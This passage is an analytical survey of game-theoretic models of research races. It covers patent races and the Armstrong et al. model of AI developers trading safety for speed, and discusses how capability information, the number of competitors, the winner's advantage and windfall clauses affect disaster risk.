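Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, uses a contest model of product innovation to conclude that the market takes too little risk. Färnstrand Damsgaard, Hjertstrand and colleagues (2017), in *Why Entrepreneurs Choose Risky R&D Projects*, reach a similar conclusion for an entrepreneur who challenges an established firm. In one example, a safe project is certain to earn 10, and a risky one earns 20 half the time and nothing otherwise. Entering the market costs 1, which the entrepreneur pays only if the project succeeds, so the risky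 project earns 9.5 on average and the safe one 9.

The entrepreneur may still be too cautious. Suppose each successful entry also takes 4 from the established firm and does nothing for consumers. Society's net benefit is then 7.5 from the risky project and 5 from the safe one. Choosing the risky project gains society 2.5 but the entrepreneur only 0.5, so the entrepreneur would reject it if it cost 1 more.

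Entry usually helps consumers by lowering prices or improving products, which is a reason to prefer the project that succeeds more often. Färnstrand Damsgaard and colleagues find that, unless the firms' products are sufficiently different, the harm to the established firm outweighs this benefit, so the entrepreneur's choice is too safe.

### When firms can see each other's research path

In the 1980s models described above, the firms choose once and cannot react to each other. If they can watch each other's research, each firm can learn from its rival's failures. Each can also influence its rival, because its own failures make the rival less confident in an approach that both are trying.

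*Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2024) studies a patent race with both effects. Two firms choose at each moment between an established method and an innovative one. The established method produces a breakthrough at a known rate. The innovative method works faster if it is good and never works if it is bad, and its quality is the same for both firms. Each firm sees which method the other is using. The longer they try the innovative method without success, the less likely they think it is to be good. The first breakthrough ends the race, and the strength of the patent determines the winner's share α of the prize, from one half to the whole.

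If the firms are equally good at using the innovative method, winner-take-all causes no distortion at any patent strength. Each firm uses whichever method currently offers the better chance of a breakthrough, which maximises the firms' joint profit and minimises the expected time to a breakthrough. This result depends on both methods leading to the same prize. Das and Klein contrast it with a model by Besanko and Wu in which the safe option is a separate project with a known income and equal competitors spend too long on the risky one.

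When firms are unequal, the weaker one persists with a risky method for too long in order to discourage the stronger. Suppose the established method produces breakthroughs at a rate of 0.1 a year for either firm. The innovative method, if good, produces them at 0.4 a year for the stronger firm and 0.2 for the weaker, and the discount rate is 0.1. The stronger firm abandons the innovative method when the probability that it is good falls to 25 per cent. The expected time to a breakthrough would be shortest if the weaker firm switched at 50 per cent, where its own breakthrough rate is the same under both methods. In a winner-take-all race, however, Das and Klein's formulas imply that it continues until the probability falls to about 44 per cent. Continuing past 50 per cent slows its own progress, but its lack of success makes the stronger firm give up the innovative method sooner.

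Firms that maximise their joint profit make the opposite error. The weaker firm then leaves the innovative method at about 72 per cent, so that its failures do not discourage its more productive partner too soon. The patent strength that minimises the expected time to a breakthrough lies between equal sharing and winner-take-all:

α = (r + λ₀) / (r + 2λ₀),

where r is the discount rate and λ₀ is the breakthrough rate of the established method. In the example, the winner should receive two thirds of the prize.

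Das and Klein suggest that this effect may help explain why pharmaceutical research became less productive between 1990 and 2010, while investment shifted towards riskier areas and an international agreement strengthened patents. The timing fits their model but does not separate the effect of discouraging rivals from that of other changes in the industry.

Visible choices can also lead to efficient research when firms are alike in all relevant ways but their projects differ. In Chatterjee and Evans (2004), *Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure*, two firms repeatedly choose between two projects and see each other's past choices. Their search is efficient if the projects differ only in how likely each is to be the right one. If the projects also differ in cost, the firms may duplicate each other's work too much or too little.

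Seeing a rival's choice of method is less useful if the rival can hide what it has learned. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) examines a race in which a firm privately discovers that a risky approach is a dead end. The firm benefits if its competitor keeps working on that approach, so it does not disclose the failure. The competitor then wastes time and money on the dead end, and society receives the innovation later, if at all.

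## When corner-cutting endangers everyone, how does knowledge of capabilities change the risk?

A firm that hides a dead end from its rival wastes the rival's money and delays the invention. When a careless winner can ruin every competitor, what the teams know also affects the chance of a disaster. In a model published in *AI & Society* in 2016, three years after the technical report, Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

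### The trade-off each team faces

The race works the same way with n teams as with two. Capabilities are independent random draws between 0 and μ. The team with the highest performance (capability minus safety level) always wins, and only the winner's safety level s affects the danger.

Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The disaster could be the end of humanity, but Bova and colleagues note that an accident leading to a complete ban on the technology would also hit all firms equally.

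Suppose a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε. It then wins some races that a rival would have won. Each of those races is worth about s to the team instead of (1 − e)s, a gain of es. But in the races it would have won anyway, its technology is more dangerous by ε. When teams do not know their rivals' capabilities, the equilibrium is where this gain and loss balance.

### No information

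If no team knows any capability, all teams choose the same s in a symmetric equilibrium, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts s by a small ε overtakes its best rival only if that rival was ahead by less than ε, which has probability ε/μ regardless of the number of teams. With more teams, the top two are more likely to be close together, but any one team is less likely to be the runner-up, and these two effects cancel.

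The expected gain from the cut is therefore es × ε/μ, and the expected loss is ε × 1/n. They are equal when

s = μ/(en).

When μ is less than en, every team chooses s = μ/(en), and the disaster risk is 1 − μ/(en). Above that level of safety, a team would gain by cutting it, and below that level, by adding more. When μ is at least en, a team gains nothing by cutting safety even from s = 1, so every team chooses full safety and the risk is zero.

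With two teams and e = 1, the safety level is 1/2 at μ = 1, so half of all races end in disaster. At μ = 2 both teams take every precaution and the risk is zero because, by assumption, full precautions remove all danger.

### Private information

If each team knows its own capability x, it follows a rule s(x). Armstrong and colleagues assume that performance rises with capability, since a stronger team that did worse could discard some of its capability. The strongest team therefore always wins, and a team with capability x wins with probability (x/μ)^(n−1), the chance that all its rivals are weaker.

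A cut of ε now gives the team the performance of a slightly stronger team, one with capability x + ε/(1 − s′(x)), where s′(x) is the slope of the rule. The slope matters because stronger teams spend part of their advantage on safety. Their performances are then closer together than their capabilities, and a small cut overtakes more rivals. The team's chance of winning rises by

ε (n − 1)x^(n−2) / ((1 − s′(x)) μ^(n−1)).

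Multiplying this by es gives the gain. The loss is ε(x/μ)^(n−1). Setting them equal and cancelling the common terms leaves

e(n − 1) s(x) = x(1 − s′(x)).

A rule proportional to capability, s(x) = ax, has slope a and satisfies this equation if e(n − 1)a = 1 − a. The solution is

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. The equation has other solutions, but their safety levels leave the range from 0 to 1 as x approaches zero.

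With two teams and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of half its capability. The stronger of two random teams has an average capability of 2μ/3, so the winner's average safety level is μ/3. The disaster risk is therefore 2/3 at μ = 1 and 1/3 at μ = 2.

### Public information

If all teams know all capabilities, only the leader and the closest laggard matter. Let Δ be the leader's lead in capability and s the leader's safety level. To overtake, the laggard has to make up the lead by being less careful, so its safety level must be just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it receives (1 − e)s. The laggard is indifferent when

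s − Δ = (1 − e)s, or s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if its lead Δ is at least e. This is the safest it can be without the laggard overtaking it, and being less safe would add unnecessary risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that the laggard chooses 1 − e times the leader's safety level. This puts the laggard level with the leader in performance, so the leader still has to compete. When e = 1, the laggard abandons safety altogether, because it receives nothing unless it wins.

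The average lead among n random teams is μ/(n + 1). With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the leader's average safety level is therefore 1/3 and the disaster risk is 2/3, the same as under private information. At μ = 2 the average lead is 2/3, but any lead beyond 1 adds nothing to safety, which cannot exceed 1, so the average safety level is 7/12 and the risk is 5/12.

The table shows the disaster risk for two teams with e = 1.

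| Capability range μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 0% | 8.3% | 22.9% |
| 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |

Auction theory explains why private and public information give the same risk in the first two rows. When e = 1, a team is like a bidder in an auction. Its capability corresponds to its valuation of the item, its performance to its bid, and its safety level to the profit it keeps if it wins. On average, a winning bidder who knows only its own valuation keeps as much profit as one who knows all the valuations and narrowly outbids the runner-up. The comparison no longer holds above μ = 1, where some leaders have a larger lead than they can turn into safety.

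The risk falls in every column as capability matters more. When μ is close to zero, teams take almost no precautions, whatever they know. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines μ, but they suggest steering research towards approaches where teams gain little by cutting precautions.

### Why ignorance is safer

Three pairs of teams, all with μ = 1 and e = 1, show how the disaster risk changes with what the teams know.

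| Capabilities | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 50% | 55% | 20% |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 50% | 85% | 80% |

Private information makes all three races more dangerous than no information does. Even a team with the highest possible capability of 1 chooses a safety level of only 0.5, the level that every team chooses when it knows nothing. Strong teams get no safer because weak teams cut their safety most, which brings all performances closer together. Performances are spread over a range of only 0.5, compared with 1 under no information (the same range as capabilities), so a small cut in safety is twice as likely to change the winner.

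The damage comes entirely from how the teams respond to one another. Suppose one team secretly learns its own capability, x, while its rival knows nothing and keeps its safety level at 0.5. The informed team's best safety level is (x + 0.5)/2, which ranges from 0.25 for the weakest team to 0.75 for the strongest. Its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.27, and the disaster risk falls slightly, from 50 per cent to 48 per cent. When both teams know their own capabilities and take this into account, the risk rises to 67 per cent and each team's expected payoff falls to 0.17. Armstrong and colleagues describe their result as a special case of an information hazard, and in this example the hazard harms the teams as well as others.

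Public information about capabilities can raise or lower the risk. A leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful, as in the race between 0.9 and 0.1. A leader that knows a rival is just behind has to give up nearly all its safety. Roussel and colleagues likewise find, in a model where two states know their capabilities and either pause or race, that the temptation to race is greatest when they are nearly level.

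When μ is large, public information is much more dangerous than private information. With private information, a team takes risks only if its capability is low. Since the strongest team wins, the winner takes risks only if all n teams are weak, which has probability proportional to 1/μⁿ. With public information, the winner takes risks if the second-strongest team is close behind, which has probability proportional to 1/μ.

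At μ = 4, for example, two teams with private information and e = 1 run some risk of disaster only if both have capabilities below 2. This happens in a quarter of races, and the average risk in those races is one third. With public information, the leader takes risks whenever its lead is below 1, which happens in 44 per cent of races. Teams with capabilities of 3.9 and 3.8 would both take full precautions if each knew only its own capability, but the leader's safety level would be 0.1 if they knew each other's.

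Private information is not always the safer of the two. When both μ and e are low, the order can reverse.

### More competitors

Adding teams never makes the race safer under no information or public information. With no information, a given cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But in a race of n teams, the team would have won anyway only 1/n of the time, so with more rivals it bears less of the danger it creates. With public information, adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the leader and the second-placed team.

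The effect under private information depends on how many teams there already are. The table shows the disaster risk at μ = 4 when a rival's safe win is worth half as much as one's own (e = 0.5).

| Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 3.1% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |
| 10 | 20% | 33.9% | 44.0% |

Armstrong and colleagues say the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five because the winner among many teams is less likely to be weak. More rivals also make each team less careful, though. Teams need a capability of at least 1.5 to take full precautions when there are two of them, and at least 3 when there are five. As a result, the winner takes some risk in 14 per cent of races with two teams and 24 per cent with five. But when the best of five teams falls short of the level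 needed for full precautions, it is usually close, so the average risk in those races is one sixth, compared with one third when there are two teams.

As the number of teams keeps growing, the loss of caution outweighs the better quality of the winner. In this example, the risk is lowest with three or four teams and about seven times as high with ten teams as with two.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They see a case for splitting teams only in very specific situations, and point out that the new teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities.

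Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about mergers using a different model. In it, an industry has a fixed pool of resources, and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, they put more of it in total into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an account of the research from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it might as well race and hope to win.

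The critical number also determines whether giving each firm more resources is safe. Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but when there are few firms, they can also lower the risk, because firms spend part of them on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests that a government might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Restricting computing power when there are few firms could increase the risk.

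One of the three researchers had earlier found that the number of competitors has the opposite effect. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that every competitor uses its own version of the technology and that a catastrophe occurs if any version exceeds an unknown limit. Otherwise, a competitor with a more powerful version is more likely to win the prize. As long as the prize is worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe, two competitors are the worst case, and adding more makes the safest equilibrium safer.

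In Polborn's example, the prize is worth a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, which corresponds to e of about 0.09. If a small advantage in power matters a great deal, the formula gives a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe with two competitors, 32 per cent with five and 21 per cent with ten. These figures are for the most careful equilibrium. In another equilibrium, everyone is as reckless as possible, because one competitor's restraint does not reduce the danger if the others show no restraint.

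The two models differ on the effect of adding competitors because carelessness endangers a competitor differently in each. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's carelessness can hurt it only if it wins, which becomes less likely as rivals are added. In Polborn's, a competitor that pushes beyond everyone else raises its own risk of catastrophe whether or not it wins. That risk stays about the same as rivals are added, but the reward shrinks because a small advance is less likely to beat all of them. Armstrong and colleagues' model suits a technology that only the first team ever uses, while Polborn's suits one that several competitors release and keep making more powerful.

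In Gan's model, as in Polborn's, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys every laboratory's stake, but more laboratories still mean more danger. Gan first assumes that when all laboratories do research at the same pace, the total hazard does not depend on how many there are. As more laboratories join, each adds a smaller share of that total, so it has less reason to slow down and races harder. If every laboratory instead brings its own fixed hazard, each may do less research as others join. The total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, because a catastrophe can start in more places.

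### Large changes in safety

Armstrong and colleagues derive the equilibria for no information and private information by considering only small changes in safety, but in both cases no team would gain from a large change either. For example, with two teams, no information, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team expects a payoff of 0.25 at the equilibrium safety level of 0.5. A team that cut its safety to 0.3 would win 68 per cent of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.204, while raising it to 0.7 would reduce its chance of winning to 32 per cent and its expected payoff to 0.224.

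With private information, a team with capability 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has an expected payoff of 0.18. Its expected payoff would be 0.16 at a safety level of either 0.2 or 0.4. The same calculation with other values of n, μ and e also shows no gain from a large change in safety level.

The public case has a different weakness, because the argument from the laggard's indifference gives only the highest safety level at which the leader can still win. When e is below 1, lower levels can also be equilibria if the leader wins ties. Suppose that e = 0.5 and the lead is 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a safety level of 0.2 for the leader and 0.1 for the laggard, but 0.15 and 0.05 would also be stable. The leader would lose if it became any safer. The laggard would have to cut its safety below 0.05 to win, and that win would be worth less to it than the 0.075 it gets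 when the leader wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give a reason to choose the safest of these equilibria. They prove that under the logistic rule, which leaves some room for luck, the race has only one equilibrium in pure strategies (those without deliberate randomness). As the role of luck shrinks towards zero, the leader's safety level in that equilibrium approaches Δ/e.

### Fixed capabilities and a single choice

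In the model, a team can improve its performance only by becoming less careful, whereas real teams can also hire people or buy equipment. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend holding capabilities fixed by arguing that such races are usually too short for states to increase their military budgets greatly. Their own account of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, gives some reason to doubt this. They say the United States drastically increased funding once success looked more certain, until the project cost 0.4 per cent of national income.

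If teams can buy capability, public information may be less dangerous than the model suggests. In the earlier example of A with capability 0.7 and B with 0.6, setting e = 1 gives A a safety level of 0.1, so the disaster risk is 90 per cent. Suppose each team can buy another 0.2 of capability before the race, at a cost of 0.05 on the scale where a safe win is worth 1. Buying is worth at least 0.1 to A whatever B does. B expects A to buy and would still be behind if it bought too, so it does not. A's lead grows to 0.3 and the risk falls to 70 per cent. In this example, the leader spends money to stay ahead and cuts safety less. If capability were cheaper for the laggard than for the leader, the gap could close instead and the race could become more dangerous.

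The teams in the model also choose their safety levels once, at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a long series of small safety cuts, but that would be a race with many moves, in which a team could foresee that its rival will respond to each cut. A team might also become more careful as its technology nears completion and the dangers become easier to see.

The order of moves alone can change the result. Suppose A is ahead by 0.1 and e = 0.5. If both choose at once, A's safety level is 0.2 and B's expected payoff is 0.1. If A has to choose first, nothing changes, because B would still overtake A if A chose a higher safety level. But if B can commit to full precautions first, A can take full precautions too and still win. The disaster risk then falls from 80 per cent to zero. B still loses the race, but its expected payoff rises to 0.5.

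Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar benefit from commitment. In their model, when a firm credibly promises to move more slowly and safely, its competitors slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment and can both pause while their technology is only a little more advanced than is safe.

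### Teams that do not know their own strength

The model's safest case is the hardest to find in practice, because organisations usually know something about their own abilities. Armstrong and colleagues defend it by arguing that AI researchers in 2013 knew their resources but not how hard the problem was or which approaches were most likely to succeed.

This defence works better when teams are unsure which approach will work than when they are unsure how hard the task is. The model assumes that a team does not know how it compares with its rivals. A team with more money cannot tell whether it is ahead if the teams are pursuing different ideas and nobody knows which will work. But if they are all pursuing the same idea, it can still expect to finish first, even if nobody knows how long the work will take.

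Much of the predicted harm from information depends on the case in which teams start out not knowing their own capabilities. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent when teams learn their own capabilities, and doesn't change when they also learn their rivals'. At μ = 2, it rises from zero to 33 per cent when they learn their own, and to 42 per cent when they also learn their rivals'. If real teams always have a fair idea of their own strength, only the smaller increase, from learning about rivals, can occur.

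The model also separates information about capability from information about danger. Every team already knows exactly how much risk each safety level carries, so a team that learns it is strong learns nothing about what might go wrong. In practice, a team that tests how capable its technology is may also learn how dangerous it is. If it found more danger than it expected, it would have reason to be more careful, which could offset some or all of the effect of knowing its position in the race.

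## How does the size of the winner's advantage change the risk?

Two firms competing for customers usually have less to fear from each other's success than two states that each expect the winner to dominate the loser. In the safety race, the winner's advantage e represents this difference. A smaller e gives a team less reason to cut corners, but how much safer the race becomes depends on what the teams know.

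### Risk at different values of e

With two teams and a capability range of μ = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for the disaster risk reduce to

- no information: 1 − 1/(2e), or zero if e is 0.5 or less
- private information: 1 − 2/(3(1 + e))
- public information: e − e²/3.

| Winner's advantage e | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
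| 0.75 | 33.3% | 61.9% | 56.3% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 46.7% | 22.9% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 39.4% | 9.7% |
| close to 0 | 0% | 33.3% | 0% |

The risk falls in every column as e falls, but at very different rates. With no information, no team benefits from cutting safety when e is 0.5 or below. With public information, the leader takes full precautions whenever its lead is at least e. No race has such a lead at e = 1, but a quarter do at e = 0.5 and 56 per cent do at e = 0.25.

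Private information is the most dangerous case in this table whenever e is below 1. Public information becomes the more dangerous of the two only if the capability range is large enough. For two teams and μ of at least 1 + e, the risk is (1 + e)²/(3μ²) under private information and e/μ − e²/(3μ²) under public information. They are equal when

μ = ((1 + e)² + e²) / (3e),

which holds for e up to about 0.62. At e = 0.5, the two risks cross at μ = 5/3, where both are 27 per cent. At e = 0.1, they do not cross until μ is about 4.1. Emery-Xu and colleagues print this condition with a cube in place of the first square, which would put the crossing at 2.4 for e = 0.5 and does not fit the risk formulas.

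Because of this reversal, Armstrong and colleagues would encourage teams to share what they know about their capabilities when μ and e are both low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They also suggest lowering e by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims, but they note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

### Why a tiny advantage is enough under private information

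Surprisingly, a third of races in the last row of the table end in disaster, even though the teams hardly care who wins.

The weakest teams are the first to gain from cutting precautions. Suppose that e = 0.1 and both teams plan to take full precautions. A team that finds its capability is zero cannot win with full precautions, and being a little less careful adds risk only if it makes the team win. Its best safety level is 0.95, which raises its expected payoff from 0.90 to 0.9025. Every team with a capability below 0.1 has a similar reason to cut precautions.

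Slightly stronger teams now lose some races they would have won, so they cut their safety too. The weakest team is then last again and loses nothing by cutting further. This can stop only when the weakest team has no safety left to cut, at which point its performance is zero. Since performance rises with capability, every stronger team must perform above zero, so its safety must be below its capability. When μ = 1, the winner of a two-team race has an average capability of 2/3. Its average safety is therefore below 2/3, and the disaster risk cannot be less than 1/3 at any e above zero.

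Public information can make the stronger team more cautious. When a team with capability 0.7 races one with capability 0.6 and e = 0.01, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.69 if it knows only its own capability. If both capabilities are public, it takes full precautions, because the weaker team would have to give up 0.1 of safety for a win worth only 0.01 more to it than losing.

This unravelling depends on the rule that the better performance always wins. Under the logistic rule, even the weakest team wins occasionally, and its own carelessness can then hurt it. Let P be the least careful team's chance of winning. Cutting its precautions by ε raises P by at most mPε, where m is the decisiveness, and each extra win is worth at most e to the team. The gain is therefore at most emPε, while the loss is Pε. If e is below 1/m, the least careful team always prefers to be more careful,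 so the only equilibrium is full precautions by every team. With m = 10, this holds for every e below 0.1. The residual risk of one third therefore comes from assuming a race without luck, and is not a concern if luck matters.

### When disaster is worse than losing

Roussel and colleagues ask whether two states would pause the development of superintelligent AI out of self-interest. The payoffs are again 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a rival's safe win and −C for a catastrophe. Each state either races, with a safety level of s = 0.85, or pauses, with s = 1. They base the 15 per cent risk from racing on surveys of AI researchers. A state that "pauses" still works on the technology, but more slowly and under full precautions. It can still win, and if it does, no catastrophe follows.

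Let P be a state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and q = 1 − P its rival's chance. If only one state races, it multiplies its odds of winning by exp(B), where B = (1 − s)/σ and σ measures the role of luck.

Suppose first that the rival pauses. By racing, the state raises its chance of winning from P to some higher value P₁, which gains it W(P₁ − P). But each of its wins now carries a risk of 1 − s that it will receive −C instead of 1, at a cost of P₁(1 − s)(1 + C). Pausing is at least as good if

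C ≥ W q (1 − exp(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1.

If the rival races, a state that pauses lowers its own chance of winning from P to P₂. It gives up sW(P − P₂), because it now loses some races it would have won safely. In the races it still wins, it avoids the danger, which is worth P₂(1 − s)(1 + C). Pausing is then at least as good if

C ≥ s W q (exp(B) − 1) / (1 − s) − 1.

Each of the two formulas gives one threshold for the leader and another for the laggard, because q is smaller for the leader. The table shows all four thresholds for σ = 0.1.

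| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to its rival, W = 1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Equal to its rival, W = 0.7 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Ahead by 0.2, W = 1 | at any C | C above 1.4 |
| Behind by 0.2, W = 1 | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues distinguish four kinds of outcome. In one, "preemption", the only equilibrium is for both states to race. Equal states reach this outcome at W = 1 if C is below 1.6. Both would be better off if both paused, because when both race, their chances of winning stay the same and the danger increases.

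When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, equal states are in a "trust" situation, where each wants to do what the other does. At C = 5, for example, each receives 0.50 if both pause and −0.33 if both race, but a state that pauses alone receives −0.43. Both pausing and both racing are equilibria, and diplomacy could move the states from one to the other. Above 8.9, they are in "safe harmony", where each pauses whatever the other does.

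"Subversion" can occur only when one state is ahead of the other. If the lead is 0.2 and C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because the leader has slowed down. If C is above 3.6, the laggard pauses too.

The new feature is that a state must choose between full precautions and a 15 per cent risk. Making a catastrophe worse than defeat does not by itself create new kinds of outcome, because W and C affect the thresholds only through W/(1 + C), which is the winner's advantage e on the original scale. When the states are equal, a state does better by matching a rival's pause if e is below 0.39, and by pausing alone if e is below 0.10.

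That restriction makes a mutual pause look more stable than it would otherwise be. If two equal states have W = 1 and C = 2, a state whose rival pauses receives 0.50 from pausing and 0.45 from racing, so it pauses. But it would receive 0.53 if it could accept a 5 per cent risk. Roussel and colleagues mention a middle option as an extension and expect it to be rational only under very specific circumstances. For equal states with W = 1, however, a state whose rival pauses would gain from a small cut in safety whenever C is below 4. If states could cut safety by any amount, the minimum C for a stable mutual pause would therefore rise from 1.6 to 4.

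They also argue that states increasingly see the loss of control as damaging. Their evidence includes the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause and drew over 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and the AI safety institutes that followed. These events show that concern about C has grown. But the decision depends only on the ratio between C and the perceived value of winning, and the events provide little evidence about whether concern has grown faster than that value.

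### A shared catastrophe that drops out of the decision

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, the size of the catastrophe does not affect when competitors deploy AGI.

Two players can each deploy a technology of value V at a cost of I. It works safely with probability π, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The player who deploys first receives a share 1 − S of the value, and the follower receives S. Their expected payoffs are

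leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. A player prefers to lead when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). But leading has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

Suppose that I = 1, π = 0.8, D = 20 and the winner takes everything (S = 0). A player would rather lead than follow once V exceeds 1.25, but deployment is worth its risks to the leader only when V exceeds 6.25. At V = 5, the leader expects a payoff of −1 and the follower −4. If D doubles to 40, the lower limit stays at 1.25 and the upper limit rises to 11.25. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of V in which players prefer to lead at an expected loss, but it does not delay deployment by either player.

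This result depends on the assumption, built into the follower's payoff, that if one player holds back, the other immediately deploys an equally dangerous technology, so waiting prevents nothing. Roussel and colleagues' second formula gives the same result if a pausing state has no chance of winning, because pausing then never leads to a safe win and no value of C is high enough to make the state pause. In their model, C matters because a careful state still wins sometimes. Tan's own comparison with nuclear deterrence points to the same condition. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war does deter it.

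The rival might also wait. In the example with V = 5, two players who both wait receive 0, which is better than the −1 that either would get by deploying. In a single round, mutual waiting is therefore stable throughout the suicide region, as long as each player expects the other to wait. This is the "trust" situation again. Tan sets it aside by assuming that the race is already under way and that the opponent will accelerate by default. Evidence about a particular race is needed to tell whether that assumption fits it.

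The cancellation also requires both players to be equally safe. Tan considers players who each believe they are the more careful one. If a player puts its own probability of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, then with D = 20 leading is worth an additional 2, which is more than the cost of deployment. Tan calls this extra value the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the players who fear catastrophe most may hurry the most. By the same formula, a player that rates itself at 0.7 and its rival at 0.8 waits until V reaches 4.3, instead of 1.4 if it thought the two were equally safe.

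In Roussel and colleagues' model, a serious but survivable accident makes a pause more likely if it makes losing control seem worse. Tan, however, expects such "warning shots" to fail, because the winner still takes the whole prize.

### Hostile laggards

In the public-information race, the danger is greatest when the teams are nearly level. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that the effect of the gap depends on how hostile the competitors are. In their model, states decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have much chance of winning, holds back from deploying risky technology until it has drawn level, so a narrower gap means more danger. If hostility is high and the laggard is not far behind, it deploys risky technology while it trails, and the danger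 falls if it catches up.

A simplified calculation shows why both conditions matter. Suppose the leader will win safely unless the laggard deploys an immature version first. That version wins the race with probability a and causes a disaster with probability d. If it does neither, the leader wins as before. On the scale of the safety race, the laggard gains by deploying if

a e > d(1 − e).

With a = 0.3 and d = 0.1, it deploys if e is above 0.25. A laggard so far behind that a is only 0.05 deploys only if e is above 0.67. A capable laggard that catches up no longer needs the immature version, because it has had time to learn a safer way to do the same thing.

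Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can fail to make the race safer, because it may tempt competitors to start deploying risky versions they had been holding back. In the example with e = 0.3 and a = 0.3, the laggard does not use the immature version if it has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster, so there is no risk. If researchers reduce that chance to 10 per cent, the laggard deploys it, and the risk rises from zero to 10 per cent. Reducing the chance further does lower the risk, because the laggard is already deploying.

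### Sharing the prize

If a large advantage for the winner makes the race dangerous, competitors could agree in advance that the winner will share the gains. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" for AI firms, in which a firm promises to donate much of any extremely large profit to good causes. Bova and colleagues add the clause to the safety race.

The winner donates a share τ of its prize. Firms may value the donations less than the profits, and Bova and colleagues measure the difference with a "donation enmity" d between 0 and 1. At d = 0 a firm values a donated prize as much as its own, and at d = 1 it thinks the donation is as bad as a disaster. Both winner and loser enjoy the donated part equally, so firms behave as if the winner's advantage had fallen from e to

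e′ = e(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

For example, a pledge of 90 per cent with d = 0.2 lowers e from 0.5 to about 0.06. With two firms and μ = 1, the disaster risk under public information falls from 42 per cent to 6 per cent. Under private information it falls only from 56 per cent to 37 per cent, because of the unravelling among weak teams. A pledge of the entire prize removes the risk in both cases, because nobody then gains by winning.

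Firms may sign the clause out of self-interest, especially in more dangerous races. If they pledge everything before they know their capabilities, each can count on 1 − d. In Bova and colleagues' typical example, with two firms, μ = 2, e = 0.5 and public information during the race, a firm expects 0.58 without a clause, so it gains from a full pledge if d is below 0.42. In a more dangerous race, with μ = 1 and e = 1, it expects only 0.17 without a clause, so it gains from a full pledge if d is below 0.83.

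Firms can also agree on a clause after they learn who is ahead. In the earlier example, A and B have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.6. If e = 0.5 and d = 0.2, A's safety level without a clause is 0.2, so A's expected payoff is 0.2 and B's is 0.1. The smallest pledge that produces full safety is 83 per cent of the prize. This pledge raises A's expected payoff to 0.83 and B's to 0.75.

A firm that learns it has a comfortable lead would want to withdraw from an early clause, so Bova and colleagues' conclusion that firms would rarely want to do so is too strong. In 56 per cent of races in their typical example, the leader is far enough ahead to take full precautions without any clause, and it would rather keep its prize. Its withdrawal would add no danger in those races, but a leader with a slightly smaller lead might also withdraw from a full pledge and then take some risk. Bova and colleagues suggest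 that firms could renegotiate the clause as they learn more.

The clause can take effect only once every competitor has joined, which stops firms from waiting for others to sign. Making the winner pay is harder because, as O'Keefe and colleagues recognised, a firm with an enormous windfall might be able to obstruct the courts.

Tan calculates how much of the value the follower must receive for competitors to deploy no earlier than their joint interest requires:

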